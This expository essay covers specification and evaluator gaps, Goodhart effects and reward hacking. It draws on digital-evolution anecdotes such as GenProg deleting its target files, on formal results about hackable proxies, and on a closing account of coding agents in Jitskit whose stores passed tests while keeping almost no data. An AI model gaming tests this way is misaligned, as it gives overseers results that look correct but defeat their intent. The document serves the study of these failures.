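# The gap between what a specification means and what an optimiser can measure, and how revising the specification narrows it

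## Intent, specification and measurement

A person who gives a task to an automated search, such as an evolutionary algorithm or a coding agent working in a loop, must describe the task in words and then turn it into a scoring procedure. Either step can omit part of what the person wants. The person's *intent* is everything they want from the result, including requirements they never thought to write down but would reject a result on sight for breaking. The *specification* is the written statement of the task's goals, its constraints and the conditions under which the result has to work. An *evaluator* scores candidates during the search, and it may be a program, a test suite, a proof checker, a trained model or a person. The *optimiser* is any process that searches for candidates with high scores. Because the score decides which candidates survive, it is a *proxy*, a measured quantity that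 stands in for the intent.

A *specification gap* arises when the person leaves out a requirement they meant to include. An *evaluator gap* arises when a requirement is written down but the evaluator fails to measure it or measures it wrongly. Suppose for simplicity that every candidate either passes or fails. Let *I* be the set of candidates the person would accept, *S* the set that meets the written specification, and *E* the set that the evaluator passes. There is a specification gap if some candidates in *S* are outside *I*, and an evaluator gap if some in *E* are outside *S*. The optimiser may return anything in *E*. Fixing an evaluator gap requires better measurement of something already decided, while fixing a specification gap requires a decision about what the person wants.

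An evaluator can also reject work that the person would have accepted. A problem statement can permit several right answers to one input, and a test that expects only one of them fails a correct program that returns another. This is partly why Brown University teaches students to write programs that check other programs.

No instrument can determine whether the specification *S* matches the intent *I*. *Intent Formalization* (2026), an article on AI-written code, calls the distance between informal requirements and precise program behaviour the "intent gap". It identifies validating specifications as the central bottleneck, because only the user can judge whether a specification is correct.

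### A sorting program under four specifications

Sorting a list is a good small example because everybody knows what the result should look like. The programming tutorial *Choosing properties in practice, part 1*, from F# for Fun and Profit, works through this example using *property-based testing*, in which a tool generates random inputs (100 for each property here) and checks whether the output has a stated property. For each property, the tutorial imagines a malicious developer who wants to pass the tests without doing the work, which is a fair model of an optimiser.

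The first specification requires only that each element of the output be less than or equal to the next. A function that always returns the empty list passes all 100 tests, because an empty list has no pair of elements out of order.

If the specification also requires the output to be as long as the input, the empty list fails, but a list of zeros of the right length passes. The tutorial's cheat instead repeats the first element, so [1, 2, 3] becomes [1, 1, 1].

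Both cheats throw away the data. The next version therefore rules them out by requiring the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that every value occurs exactly as often after sorting as before. For a list of whole numbers, order and permutation together leave exactly one possible output for each input, so the specification of the output is complete. *Lecture 24*, a set of course notes on property-based testing, uses a slightly looser wording. It requires ordered output with the same *set* of elements, and notes that a permutation would be more precise but takes more work to write down. A set ignores repetition, so for the input [3, 1, 3] that wording also allows the incorrect output [1, 1, 3].

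Measuring the permutation requirement was a separate problem. The tutorial's first check generated every permutation of the input and looked for the output among them. A list of ten elements has 3,628,800 permutations, so the check was far too slow on lists of ordinary size. Sorting both lists and comparing them would have been quick, but it would have relied on the function being tested. The author finally wrote a check that strikes off matching elements one at a time, which changed the evaluator but not the written requirement.

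Even a good check covers only the inputs it receives. Another of the tutorial's properties appended the smallest possible integer to each list and required it to be at the front after sorting. A function that moved that integer to the front and left everything else unsorted passed all 100 tests.

The fourth specification has to cover more than the output. Nothing so far limits running time, so a program that shuffles the list until it happens to be in order would qualify, though it would be useless on a list of fifty elements. Nothing forbids changing the input either. This doesn't matter in the tutorial's language, where a list cannot change once it exists, but in a language with changeable arrays, a program could overwrite the input with zeros and return zeros. An evaluator that reads the input only after the run would find that the output is ordered and is a permutation of the input. Copying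 the input beforehand prevents this mistake, but it does not settle whether overwriting the input is wrong in itself. A caller who needs the original order later would object, but *Lecture 24* sorts an array in place, where the program is meant to change the input.

### The anecdotes from digital evolution

The empty list has occurred in practice. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs, simulated creatures and designs inside computers. One account concerns GenProg, a system that uses evolution to repair faulty programs. It varies the code and gives more offspring to the variants that pass more tests. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests measured whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list.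 The collection cites a short 2013 paper by Westley Weimer, one of its co-authors, for this account.

GenProg produced two more cases. In one experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with a target stored in text files. One variant deleted the target files when it ran, and with nothing left to compare, the evaluator gave perfect scores to that variant and all its peers. In another project, the researchers capped processor use to prevent runaway computation, and GenProg evolved programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. A limit on running time in the sorting example would likewise depend on how that time is measured. Lehman and colleagues report that in all three cases, changing the fitness function (the score that steers an evolutionary search) or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs.

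The collection contains 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions as a kind of "greatest hits", so it cannot show how often such things happen. However, its contributors think the most common surprise in their field is probably a mismatch between what they meant to select and what they selected.

### What a search brings to light

The requirement that sorting preserves the data is an *invariant*, a property that must hold in every state or run, whether or not a test checks it. Experts often leave invariants out of a specification because no colleague would violate them. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms as the score. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to rule this out, but the next run broke a different physical law. They then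 ended the collaboration. An evolved lens system beat earlier designs by a factor of two and met the formal specification, but it contained a lens more than 20 metres thick.

Other failures come from an *unmeasured assumption*, a condition that the author takes for granted and the evaluator does not check. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted simulated agents to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They randomised which objects were edible in each generation but presented food and poison in strict alternation. Networks evolved that ignored the objects almost entirely and reversed their last response. The specification did not state that the order of presentation must carry no information. Randomising the order solved the problem.

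Sometimes the author has the right quality in mind but chooses a metric that an optimiser can raise without achieving that quality. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into tall towers that never moved. He then switched to scoring the distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest. This ruled out static towers but created another loophole. Scores for some creatures improved nearly tenfold, and the animation showed a long pole with a heavy head toppling over and swinging its foot into the air.

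*Reward hacking*, or *specification gaming*, means raising the score in a way that defeats the intent, and a single instance is an *exploit*. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the search selects for score, and exploits become more likely as it increases. Keeping the best of a million candidates applies more pressure than keeping the best of ten. *Specification refinement* means revising a specification or evaluator in response to what the optimiser produced. In formal methods, the mathematical study of program correctness, the term more narrowly means replacing a specification with a stricter one.

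Refinement can take several rounds. Charles Ofria, studying how digital organisms cope with mutation, wanted to stop them from replicating any faster. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant in an isolated environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then climbed, because organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the inputs that the isolated environment always supplied. Ofria made the inputs match the ordinary environment. Organisms then evolved that performed the rate-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the check. Finally, he tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the running population and removed any organism that outpaced its ancestors. This worked because there was no longer a separate test for the organisms to recognise. A *held-out test*,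 which plays no part in the optimisation, guards against the same problem by checking whether a high score reflects the intent. Ofria's isolated environment could not serve as one, because its results determined which mutants survived.

### Silence and ambiguity

A specification can be incomplete or ambiguous. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer (1985) included both faults in a list of seven "sins" of the specifier. He used "silence" for a feature of the problem that no element of the text covers, and "ambiguity" for an element of the text that allows at least two interpretations of a feature. His paper was an early case for mathematical specifications, and in *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements*, Meyer (2018) recalls that the list was one reason it attracted attention.

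"Sort the names" is ambiguous about order, since the names could be sorted by surname or by first name. It also omits any requirement about running time. Whoever writes the evaluator for an ambiguous phrase must choose a reading, perhaps without noticing, and the optimiser will then satisfy that reading. When a requirement is omitted, there are no readings to choose between. Translating the specification into a formal language removes ambiguity, because a formal sentence has one meaning, but it does little for omissions, because a requirement missing from the English is also missing from the translation.

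*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) uses the British Highway Code as an example of text that people can follow and machines cannot. Under Rule 163, a driver who has overtaken should move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in, but the rule doesn't define how soon that is. Human learners spend much of their training on such special cases, and much of the driving test checks whether they interpret these cases the same way. The Code also has a rule against pulling out in a way that makes someone else slow down. A self-driving car can follow this rule only by making assumptions about what other drivers might do, which the Code doesn't provide.

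### Earlier accounts of the problem

Software engineers encountered this problem long before they had powerful optimisers. In 1982 William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued, in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, against the view that a specification should be finished before anyone starts building. The available technology may force a change to the specification. For example, an engineer who builds a stack (a store of items in which the last one added is the first removed) on a fixed-size array has to accept a maximum depth that the specification never mentioned. Engineers may also find improvements during implementation. An engineer adding a search command to a text editor might reuse an existing pattern-matching routine, discover that it handles wild cards, and add them to the specification. The depth limit weakens the original requirement and the wild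 cards extend it, so neither change is refinement in the narrow formal sense.

Feather's *Specification and Transformation* (1984) describes work in the same research group on Gist, a specification language designed around the ways people describe things in ordinary speech. He held that the gap between an intended ideal and its formal statement can be narrowed but never eliminated. Bringing Gist closer to human description moved it further from a runnable program. Swartout also built a tool that paraphrased Gist specifications in English, and it helped even experienced users find errors they had missed in the original notation.

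Goodhart's law, from economics, holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it directly. It is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who wrote about UK monetary policy. Campbell's law, from social science, makes a similar claim about social programmes. Lehman and colleagues invoke both to explain why evolution satisfies a fitness function as written without doing what its designers intended. Formal results on proxies later gave conditions under which this happens.

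*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) collects about 60 examples of behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the specification rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that a better algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so correct specification becomes more important as optimisers improve.

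Replacing the written reward with human judgement does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, people judged from camera footage whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera. The essay also questions the assumption that an optimiser cannot alter its own specification. A reward function must be stored somewhere, and a system acting in the real world may be able to reach it, as the GenProg variant reached its target files.

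### The Human-Proxy Gap

Yan and Cheng (2026), in *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, divide the route from intent to score more finely. Their survey covers diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and it uses the name "Human-Proxy Gap" for the structural mismatch between what users want and what the algorithm optimises. They place the losses at four steps:

1. *Intent expression.* The user conveys a wish through a prompt, a rating or a choice between images, and each of these captures only part of it.
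2. *Machine-readable representation.* The system turns the signal into attributes, constraints or preferences. "Better matching my taste" may become a matter of aesthetic quality, realism or style.
3. *Proxy construction.* Developers build something that returns a score, often a reward model trained on human ratings, and it keeps some aspects of the judgements and drops others.
4. *Objective coordination.* The system combines several scores, usually with fixed weights, although raising one may lower another.

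Losses at the first two steps are largely specification gaps, and losses at the third are evaluator gaps. Coordination does not fit neatly under either label, because every requirement may be present and properly measured while the balance between them is wrong. Yan and Cheng distinguish the gap from prediction error in the reward model, because a model can predict its target perfectly even when the target leaves out what the user cares about. Their four steps organise published work on image generation, and the survey does not measure how much intent is lost at each step.

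The survey also drops the assumption, built into the sets *I*, *S* and *E*, that *I* does not change. A user may at first want an image that follows the prompt closely, then care more about variety after seeing several candidates. Fixed weights would still reflect the earlier preference. The preferences of Swartout and Balzer's engineer changed in much the same way, since nobody had wanted the wild cards until the routine that offered them was available.

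## Why a fixed specification fails when it is optimised

People who learn what they want partly by seeing the options cannot write it all down in advance. Economists and legal scholars have studied this problem for decades because it arises whenever one person hires another. Their ideal is the *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that sets what the hired party receives for every action in every state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this analysis to reward functions, the scoring rules that guide a system as it learns by trial and error in reinforcement learning.

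### Contracts with gaps

A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not excuse the farmer if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or the buyer if the peas arrive rotten, although neither party meant to insist on delivery or payment in those cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect the reasons why such gaps are routine. People cannot foresee every circumstance. Each extra clause takes effort to think through and draft, so a sensible author stops at some point. Some conditions are left out because no court could observe or verify them at reasonable cost. In optimisation, limited foresight and the effort of drafting leave specification gaps, while unverifiable conditions leave evaluator gaps.

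Authors also leave gaps on purpose. Two firms that expect to know more next year may sign an incomplete agreement now and plan to renegotiate, or rely on a court to complete the terms if they disagree. A reward designer can similarly finish the reward now with poor information or revise it after the system has run.

The economist Oliver Hart and others studied who should decide when a contract doesn't cover a decision. In their models, the asset's owner decides, and joint profit is highest when the owner is the party whose unwritten decisions matter most. The extreme case is to sell the firm to the agent, who then has every reason to look after things that no contract covers. The equivalent for an automated optimiser would be to give it the person's true utility function, which nobody can write. In practice, when the specification leaves a choice open, the search keeps the option that scores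 higher.

Measuring one requirement better can make the overall result worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives on a measurable task can draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. By the same reasoning, adding a precise speed benchmark to a loose correctness check may lead a search to favour fast but incorrect programs.

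When a contract between people leaves gaps, courts and shared norms fill many of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from Dario Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. If a vase later stands in its path, a robot whose reward counts only boxes will knock it over. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes walks around the vase, because she expects that breaking it would make her pay for the damage, lose her job or reputation, or feel ashamed. She reads into the contract a term that nobody wrote. Courts supply such *implied terms* when a dispute reaches them, and norms do so the rest of the time.

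Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing norms into a machine would be as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms depend so heavily on context. Nobody cares about the vase if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but those same patients may care a great deal if the vase is sacred to them. They conjecture that an aligned system will have to predict, as the mover does, how the surrounding community would judge an action, and count a bad judgement against the action.

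The comparison with hired labour has a limit. A worker has interests before anyone drafts a contract, and much of contract theory is about managing them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats an artificial agent as having no inherent values, only the objective that someone programs. On this view, a conflict between person and machine can arise simply because nobody can specify the objective completely and correctly. The description fits an evolutionary search well, but it is less obviously true of a language model, which brings tendencies from earlier training to each new task.

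### What selection does to an imperfect score

A gap between what a specification means and what an optimiser can measure does no harm until the search returns a candidate on which the two differ. How soon that happens depends on the optimisation pressure, as a toy model with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose each candidate has a true value, and the evaluator gives it a score equal to that value plus a measurement error. Value and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The search draws candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

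With 100 candidates, the candidate with the highest score has an expected score of about 3.5 and an expected value of about 1.8. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any high score is error. Choosing by true value from the same 100 candidates would give an expected value of about 2.5.

Now suppose one candidate in a thousand contains an exploit, which makes it score 10 but be worth −5 to the person. The chance that *n* candidates include at least one exploit is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If any do, one of them is selected, because a candidate without an exploit has practically no chance of scoring 10 in this model.

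| Candidates compared | Winner's expected score, no exploits | Winner's expected value, no exploits | Chance of meeting an exploit | Winner's expected value, with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 9.5% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | over 99.99% | −5.0 |

The evaluator is the same in every row. A longer search always helps when there are no exploits, although the score increasingly overstates the result. When there are exploits, the same search helps a little at first and then does serious damage.

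The arithmetic also explains why inspecting candidates before the search misses the problem. A person who reads 20 candidates has a 2% chance of seeing an exploit, and would have to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. After a search over 10,000 candidates, the winner almost certainly contains an exploit. The person then only has to recognise it, which is easy if the exploit is an empty list but may be very hard if it is a subtle flaw in a large program.

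Real tasks depart from the model in several ways. Normally distributed errors are rarely very large, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result of heavy optimisation depends critically on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur, which is described by the tail of the discrepancy's distribution. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. The exploit in the toy model, a rare error of 15, is a crude version of a long tail. The model also assumes that error is independent of value, an assumption that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops in its formalisation.

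Evolutionary searches and coding agents build on earlier high-scoring candidates rather than sampling at random, so they develop a partial exploit further if it raises the score slightly. They could reach the full exploit much sooner than the table suggests.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The overstated scores and the exploit are different kinds of Goodhart effect. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of this effect, which it defines as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

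*Regressional* Goodhart is the overstatement in the toy model. It affects every inexact measure, because selecting for the goal plus noise also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates it the easiest kind to deal with, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. In the toy model, the correction is to halve the winning score, and the winner is still the best choice available.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes candidates into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Sometimes the proxy was always too simple, but this made no difference in the range people had observed. In other cases the world behaves differently beyond some threshold. For example, a wind gauge driven past its design limits may read systematically low, which changes the link between measured wind and storm damage. The search that put every carbon atom at the same point had also left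 the region where anyone would have checked the physicists' model. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal effects harder to anticipate than regressional ones because they involve a sharp change in behaviour.

*Causal* Goodhart results from acting on the world rather than only selecting from it. A planner who sites windmills using a map of wind speeds may put up so many that they slow the wind. For learned rewards, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimisation then yields longer answers that are no better.

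*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story from colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. In their formal version, the agent finds a cause of the metric that the rule-maker had treated as fixed, and changes it. GenProg's deletion of the target files fits this pattern if an evolutionary search counts as an agent.

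The boundaries are open to dispute. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the original law does not seem to be about regressional effects. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the kinds often occur together. For someone running a search, the distinction between regressional and extremal effects is probably the most useful, because more search still helps when the effect is regressional but can do severe harm when it is extremal.

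### Omitted attributes and scarce resources

The toy model assumes that exploits are harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, instead derive the harm from scarcity. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and is better off with more of each, but a resource constraint forces trade-offs among them. The person cannot list every attribute, so the robot's proxy depends on only *J* < *L* of them. The robot changes the world step by step, within the constraint, to raise the proxy as far as possible.

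If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one could still fall, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. This may not be a bad outcome, because the gains in the counted attributes could outweigh the loss.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below 0. Utility then starts at 16. As the system shifts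 resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls. When the proxy reaches its maximum, utility is 14.1, lower than at the start, even though the proxy has risen throughout.

In this version the floor of 0 limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which there is no such limit. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. When this holds, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will drive utility to or below any given level, however low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary, because if it fails, a robot can push some incomplete proxy to its limit without utility staying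 that low.

A simpler sufficient condition relies mainly on diminishing returns. An attribute's *sensitivity* is the extra utility gained per unit of resource used on it. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and the resources needed to add another unit of an attribute never become negligible.

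The same paper proves that revising the proxy can help. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. Without further assumptions this achieves nothing, because in the worst case the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which gives up an omitted attribute only when doing so helps increase the proxy. They also assume that utility and the constraint are smooth and have the usual curvature.

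The person builds each proxy from the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. Close to the current state, any increase in this proxy also increases utility. If the robot moves slowly enough to stay in that region until the next review, repeated updating is guaranteed to improve utility until the *J* + 1 most sensitive attributes are all equally sensitive. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement are the most sensitive attributes at the start, so the proxy is a good one. The same proxy becomes a bad one once all four attributes have reached 5.

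Another remedy in the model is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in utility. If the robot does this and the person keeps revising the proxy, each time pairing the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one, the process converges to the best feasible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is hard to implement.

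The unlimited loss often does not carry over to real work, because a sandbox, a backup or a fixed budget limits how far many attributes can fall, and most runs stop well short of the proxy's maximum. The reassuring result is fragile too, because its guarantee does not cover a search that discards something without gaining anything in return. The empty-list program from GenProg was not efficient in the required sense, since a genuine sort would have scored just as well on order and kept the data.

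The guarantee also requires the person to know how much they care about every attribute, including those outside the current proxy. A specification gap often exists because the person had not thought of an attribute. They may notice its loss at the next review, but only if the loss is visible. Reviews must also be frequent relative to the speed of the search, which is hard to achieve when an agent makes hundreds of changes overnight.

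Finally, the model holds utility fixed. Krakovna and colleagues describe a hypothetical traffic system that could satisfy its users either by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations easier to reach. If the system can change what people want, a rise in their reported satisfaction is weak evidence that it has served their original preferences.

### Proxies that no search could exploit

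*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that a proxy that is safe under any amount of search rarely exists. The paper studies *policies*, rules that determine how an agent acts in each situation. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given situation, while a stochastic one may choose at random with set probabilities.

Write *T*(π) for the true reward that policy π earns on average, and *P*(π) for its average proxy reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

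*P*(π′) > *P*(π) and *T*(π′) < *T*(π).

A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and *unhackable* if no such change exists. An unhackable proxy may still score two policies equally when the person would rank one above the other.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. Any gain in the proxy means the robot cleans at least one more rewarded room, and skipping the kitchen can at most cancel that gain for the owner.

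This safety depends on each policy fixing which rooms the robot cleans. Suppose instead that the robot can act at random. One policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, and earns a proxy reward of 0.6 and a true reward of 0.6. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, and earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. The proxy reward ranks the first policy higher even though its true reward is lower, so the pair of reward functions is now hackable.

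The general theorem rests on the same effect. A policy's average reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies. Average reward then rises steadily in one direction, as height does on a tilted board. If two rewards rise in different directions, some small step from any interior point increases one and decreases the other. When all stochastic policies are available, that step always leads to another permitted policy. Two rewards can therefore be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically, or if one of them is constant and so gives no guidance.

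Restricting the set of policies helps only if the restriction is drastic. Skalse and colleagues consider two restricted sets, the policies that score close to the maximum and the policies that are nearly deterministic. Both sets still contain small solid regions, so the same argument applies. A finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment, has gaps between its members. One can therefore start from the true reward and change it gradually until two policies tie, stopping before any pair reverses order. So for any true reward, and any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward.

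This second result seems to apply to a search over programs, since such a search compares finitely many candidates. However, it shows only that safe proxies exist, and gives no reason to think that the proxy somebody has actually written is one of them. Adding candidates can create new conflicts between the rewards but cannot remove any, so a proxy that is safe for the first hundred programs may be hackable for the first million.

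The theorems also assume finitely many situations and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Many evaluators, such as a test suite that passes or fails a whole program or a benchmark that reports a median time, lack the weighted-sum structure that the proofs rely on. The definition of hackability still makes sense for these evaluators, but the impossibility result does not automatically apply.

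Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts a conflict even if no search would encounter it. For example, a dishwashing reward may undervalue a solution to climate change, but this hardly matters because an agent learning to wash dishes will not find one. A hackable proxy may also do no harm in practice. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who hand-built proxy rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five, which is still often enough to worry about.

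Later work has loosened the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. This definition ignores conflicts between the proxy and the true reward that are too small or remote to leave people worse off than before. It also makes a guarantee easier to obtain, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a theorem that rules out hackability, in this sense, for the reward its method repairs. However, a policy only slightly better than the base policy counts as a success, even if it falls far short of what the person wanted.

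### Optimisers that infer what was meant

These arguments all treat the objective as the optimiser's only information about what people want. A capable language model has also learned from a vast amount of human writing, including a great deal about why an employer would object to a broken vase. Someone who asks it for a sorting routine does not normally have to add that the routine must preserve the data. On this view, the theory describes evolutionary search and older reinforcement learning, and incomplete specifications will matter less as models get better at inferring what was left out.

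A better grasp of intent reduces the risk of exploits, but a longer search can cancel the gain. In the toy model, suppose that better understanding cuts the share of exploits from one candidate per thousand to one per hundred thousand. The chance of meeting an exploit among 1,000 candidates drops from 63% to 1%, but a search 100 times as long, through 100,000 candidates, brings it back to 63%.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem still applies when a model infers only part of what a person wants, because it covers every proxy with fewer than *L* attributes. If a model infers 99 of the 100 things a person cares about and optimises those to the limit, it will still sacrifice the hundredth wherever that competes with the others for resources. The missing attribute is likely to be peculiar to the person or the occasion, since the model will have guessed the common ones. Bigger tasks have more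 such details, and researchers have measured a gap that widens with task size in software built to pass a test suite.

If the model infers every attribute and gets only the weights slightly wrong, the omission theorem no longer applies. Skalse and colleagues' result still applies, so over the set of all stochastic policies, the inferred reward is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. The conflicts between the two rewards may be too small to matter, but hackability does not measure their size, which is one reason the theory cannot settle this objection by itself.

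Where in the process the inference takes place also matters. Suppose a language model proposes programs and a benchmark selects the fastest. The model's inference about the task makes bad proposals rarer, but if an exploit appears, the benchmark will still select it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a related distinction between predicting that a community would condemn an action and attaching a penalty to that prediction. A system could predict the condemnation and still take the action if its objective included no such penalty.

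A model that recognises its uncertainty about the intended reward can instead treat the written reward as evidence about it, as in inverse reward design, or ask. If a sacred vase were in the way of urgent medical supplies, a sensible human mover would probably ask.

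## Key-value stores written by coding agents

Jitskit, a research system that a UC Berkeley group presented in May 2026, uses coding agents to write complete data-storage programs from a short specification. Some of these programs passed the tests while storing almost none of the data, even though the agents run on a language model trained on a great deal of text about databases and could be expected to fill in many requirements that nobody wrote down.

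A *key-value store* keeps each piece of data (the value) under a name (the key). A photo site might use a photo's number as the key and the image as the value. Jitskit's stores offer four operations. *Read* returns the value under a key, and *Delete* removes it. *Upsert* writes a value whether or not the key already exists. *Read-modify-write* computes a new value from the old one, for example by adding one to a counter.

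These programs are hard to write because they have to be fast. The data often exceeds the computer's memory, so the store keeps the rest on a much slower disk and has to choose which values stay in memory. It needs an index to find each value, and it has to let many threads, parallel strands of one program, read and write at once without corrupting each other's work. General-purpose stores such as FASTER and RocksDB include code for situations that a given user may never meet. Jitskit's developers argue that agents have made it practical to write a new store for a single situation and leave that code out. An optimiser with this goal needs exact information about what its user can do without.

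### Three cards and a loop

The specification consists of three cards. The *environment card* describes the machine, which in the experiments was a Google Cloud server with 64 virtual processors, 2.9 TB of fast disk and a memory budget of 3 to 32 GB. The *workload card* describes the expected traffic, including the mix of reads and writes, the size of the values and how heavily requests concentrate on popular keys. The *requirements card* lists the four operations, a rule about consistency after a crash and a ban on *torn reads*, which return part of an old value and part of a new one. It also gives the objective of completing as many operations per second as possible.

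Adding detail to the environment and workload cards generally helps, since every extra fact gives the agents something to specialise for. The requirements card is harder to get right, because adding a demand may rule out a good design, but omitting one leaves a loophole the agents can exploit.

In each round, a *planner* agent reads the cards and the record of earlier rounds and proposes a design, and a *coder* agent turns the plan into a complete program. The developers separated the two jobs because a single agent's context fills with code it has just edited, and it then tends to make small local changes instead of rethinking the structure. The experiments used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Opus 4.7 model.

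The program must then pass a *correctness check*, which includes five crash-recovery tests and a test that all 250 million keys are present after loading. If it passes, a *performance test* loads the data and counts operations for 30 seconds. Besides the score, the performance test reports *leading indicators*, such as how often threads wait for each other and how often the store finds a value in memory. A *critic* agent interprets these figures for the planner. If the store keeps evicting values from memory and then failing to find them there, the critic may conclude that the working data exceeds the cache and suggest compressing the values. The critic also keeps a list of failed designs so that the planner does not propose them again.

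On one workload with 8 GB of memory, the loop reached 2.14 million operations per second with the leading indicators and 0.57 million without them, compared with 0.93 million for FASTER. A single score cannot show whether a program is waiting for the disk or for another thread. However, *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same Berkeley group, points out that every profiler report and failed test also reveals more about what the evaluator rewards. The same feedback can therefore lead an optimiser to an exploit as well as to a better design.

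An *auditor* agent is supposed to find those exploits. It periodically reads the whole program alongside the cards and looks for behaviour that passes the tests but defeats their purpose. It can add tests to the correctness check, and every later candidate in the run must pass them. Jitskit thus refines its evaluator during the search. People can review the new tests before keeping them for other runs.

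### What "8 GB" meant

The environment card originally gave the memory budget as "8 GB". The developers meant this as a limit on everything the store uses while working, but the agent took it to mean 8 GB at idle, which left no room for the buffers and cached file pages that a store needs under load. The resulting system ran out of memory within 30 seconds. In one of their early corrections, the developers added a field for headroom, set at roughly 15%.

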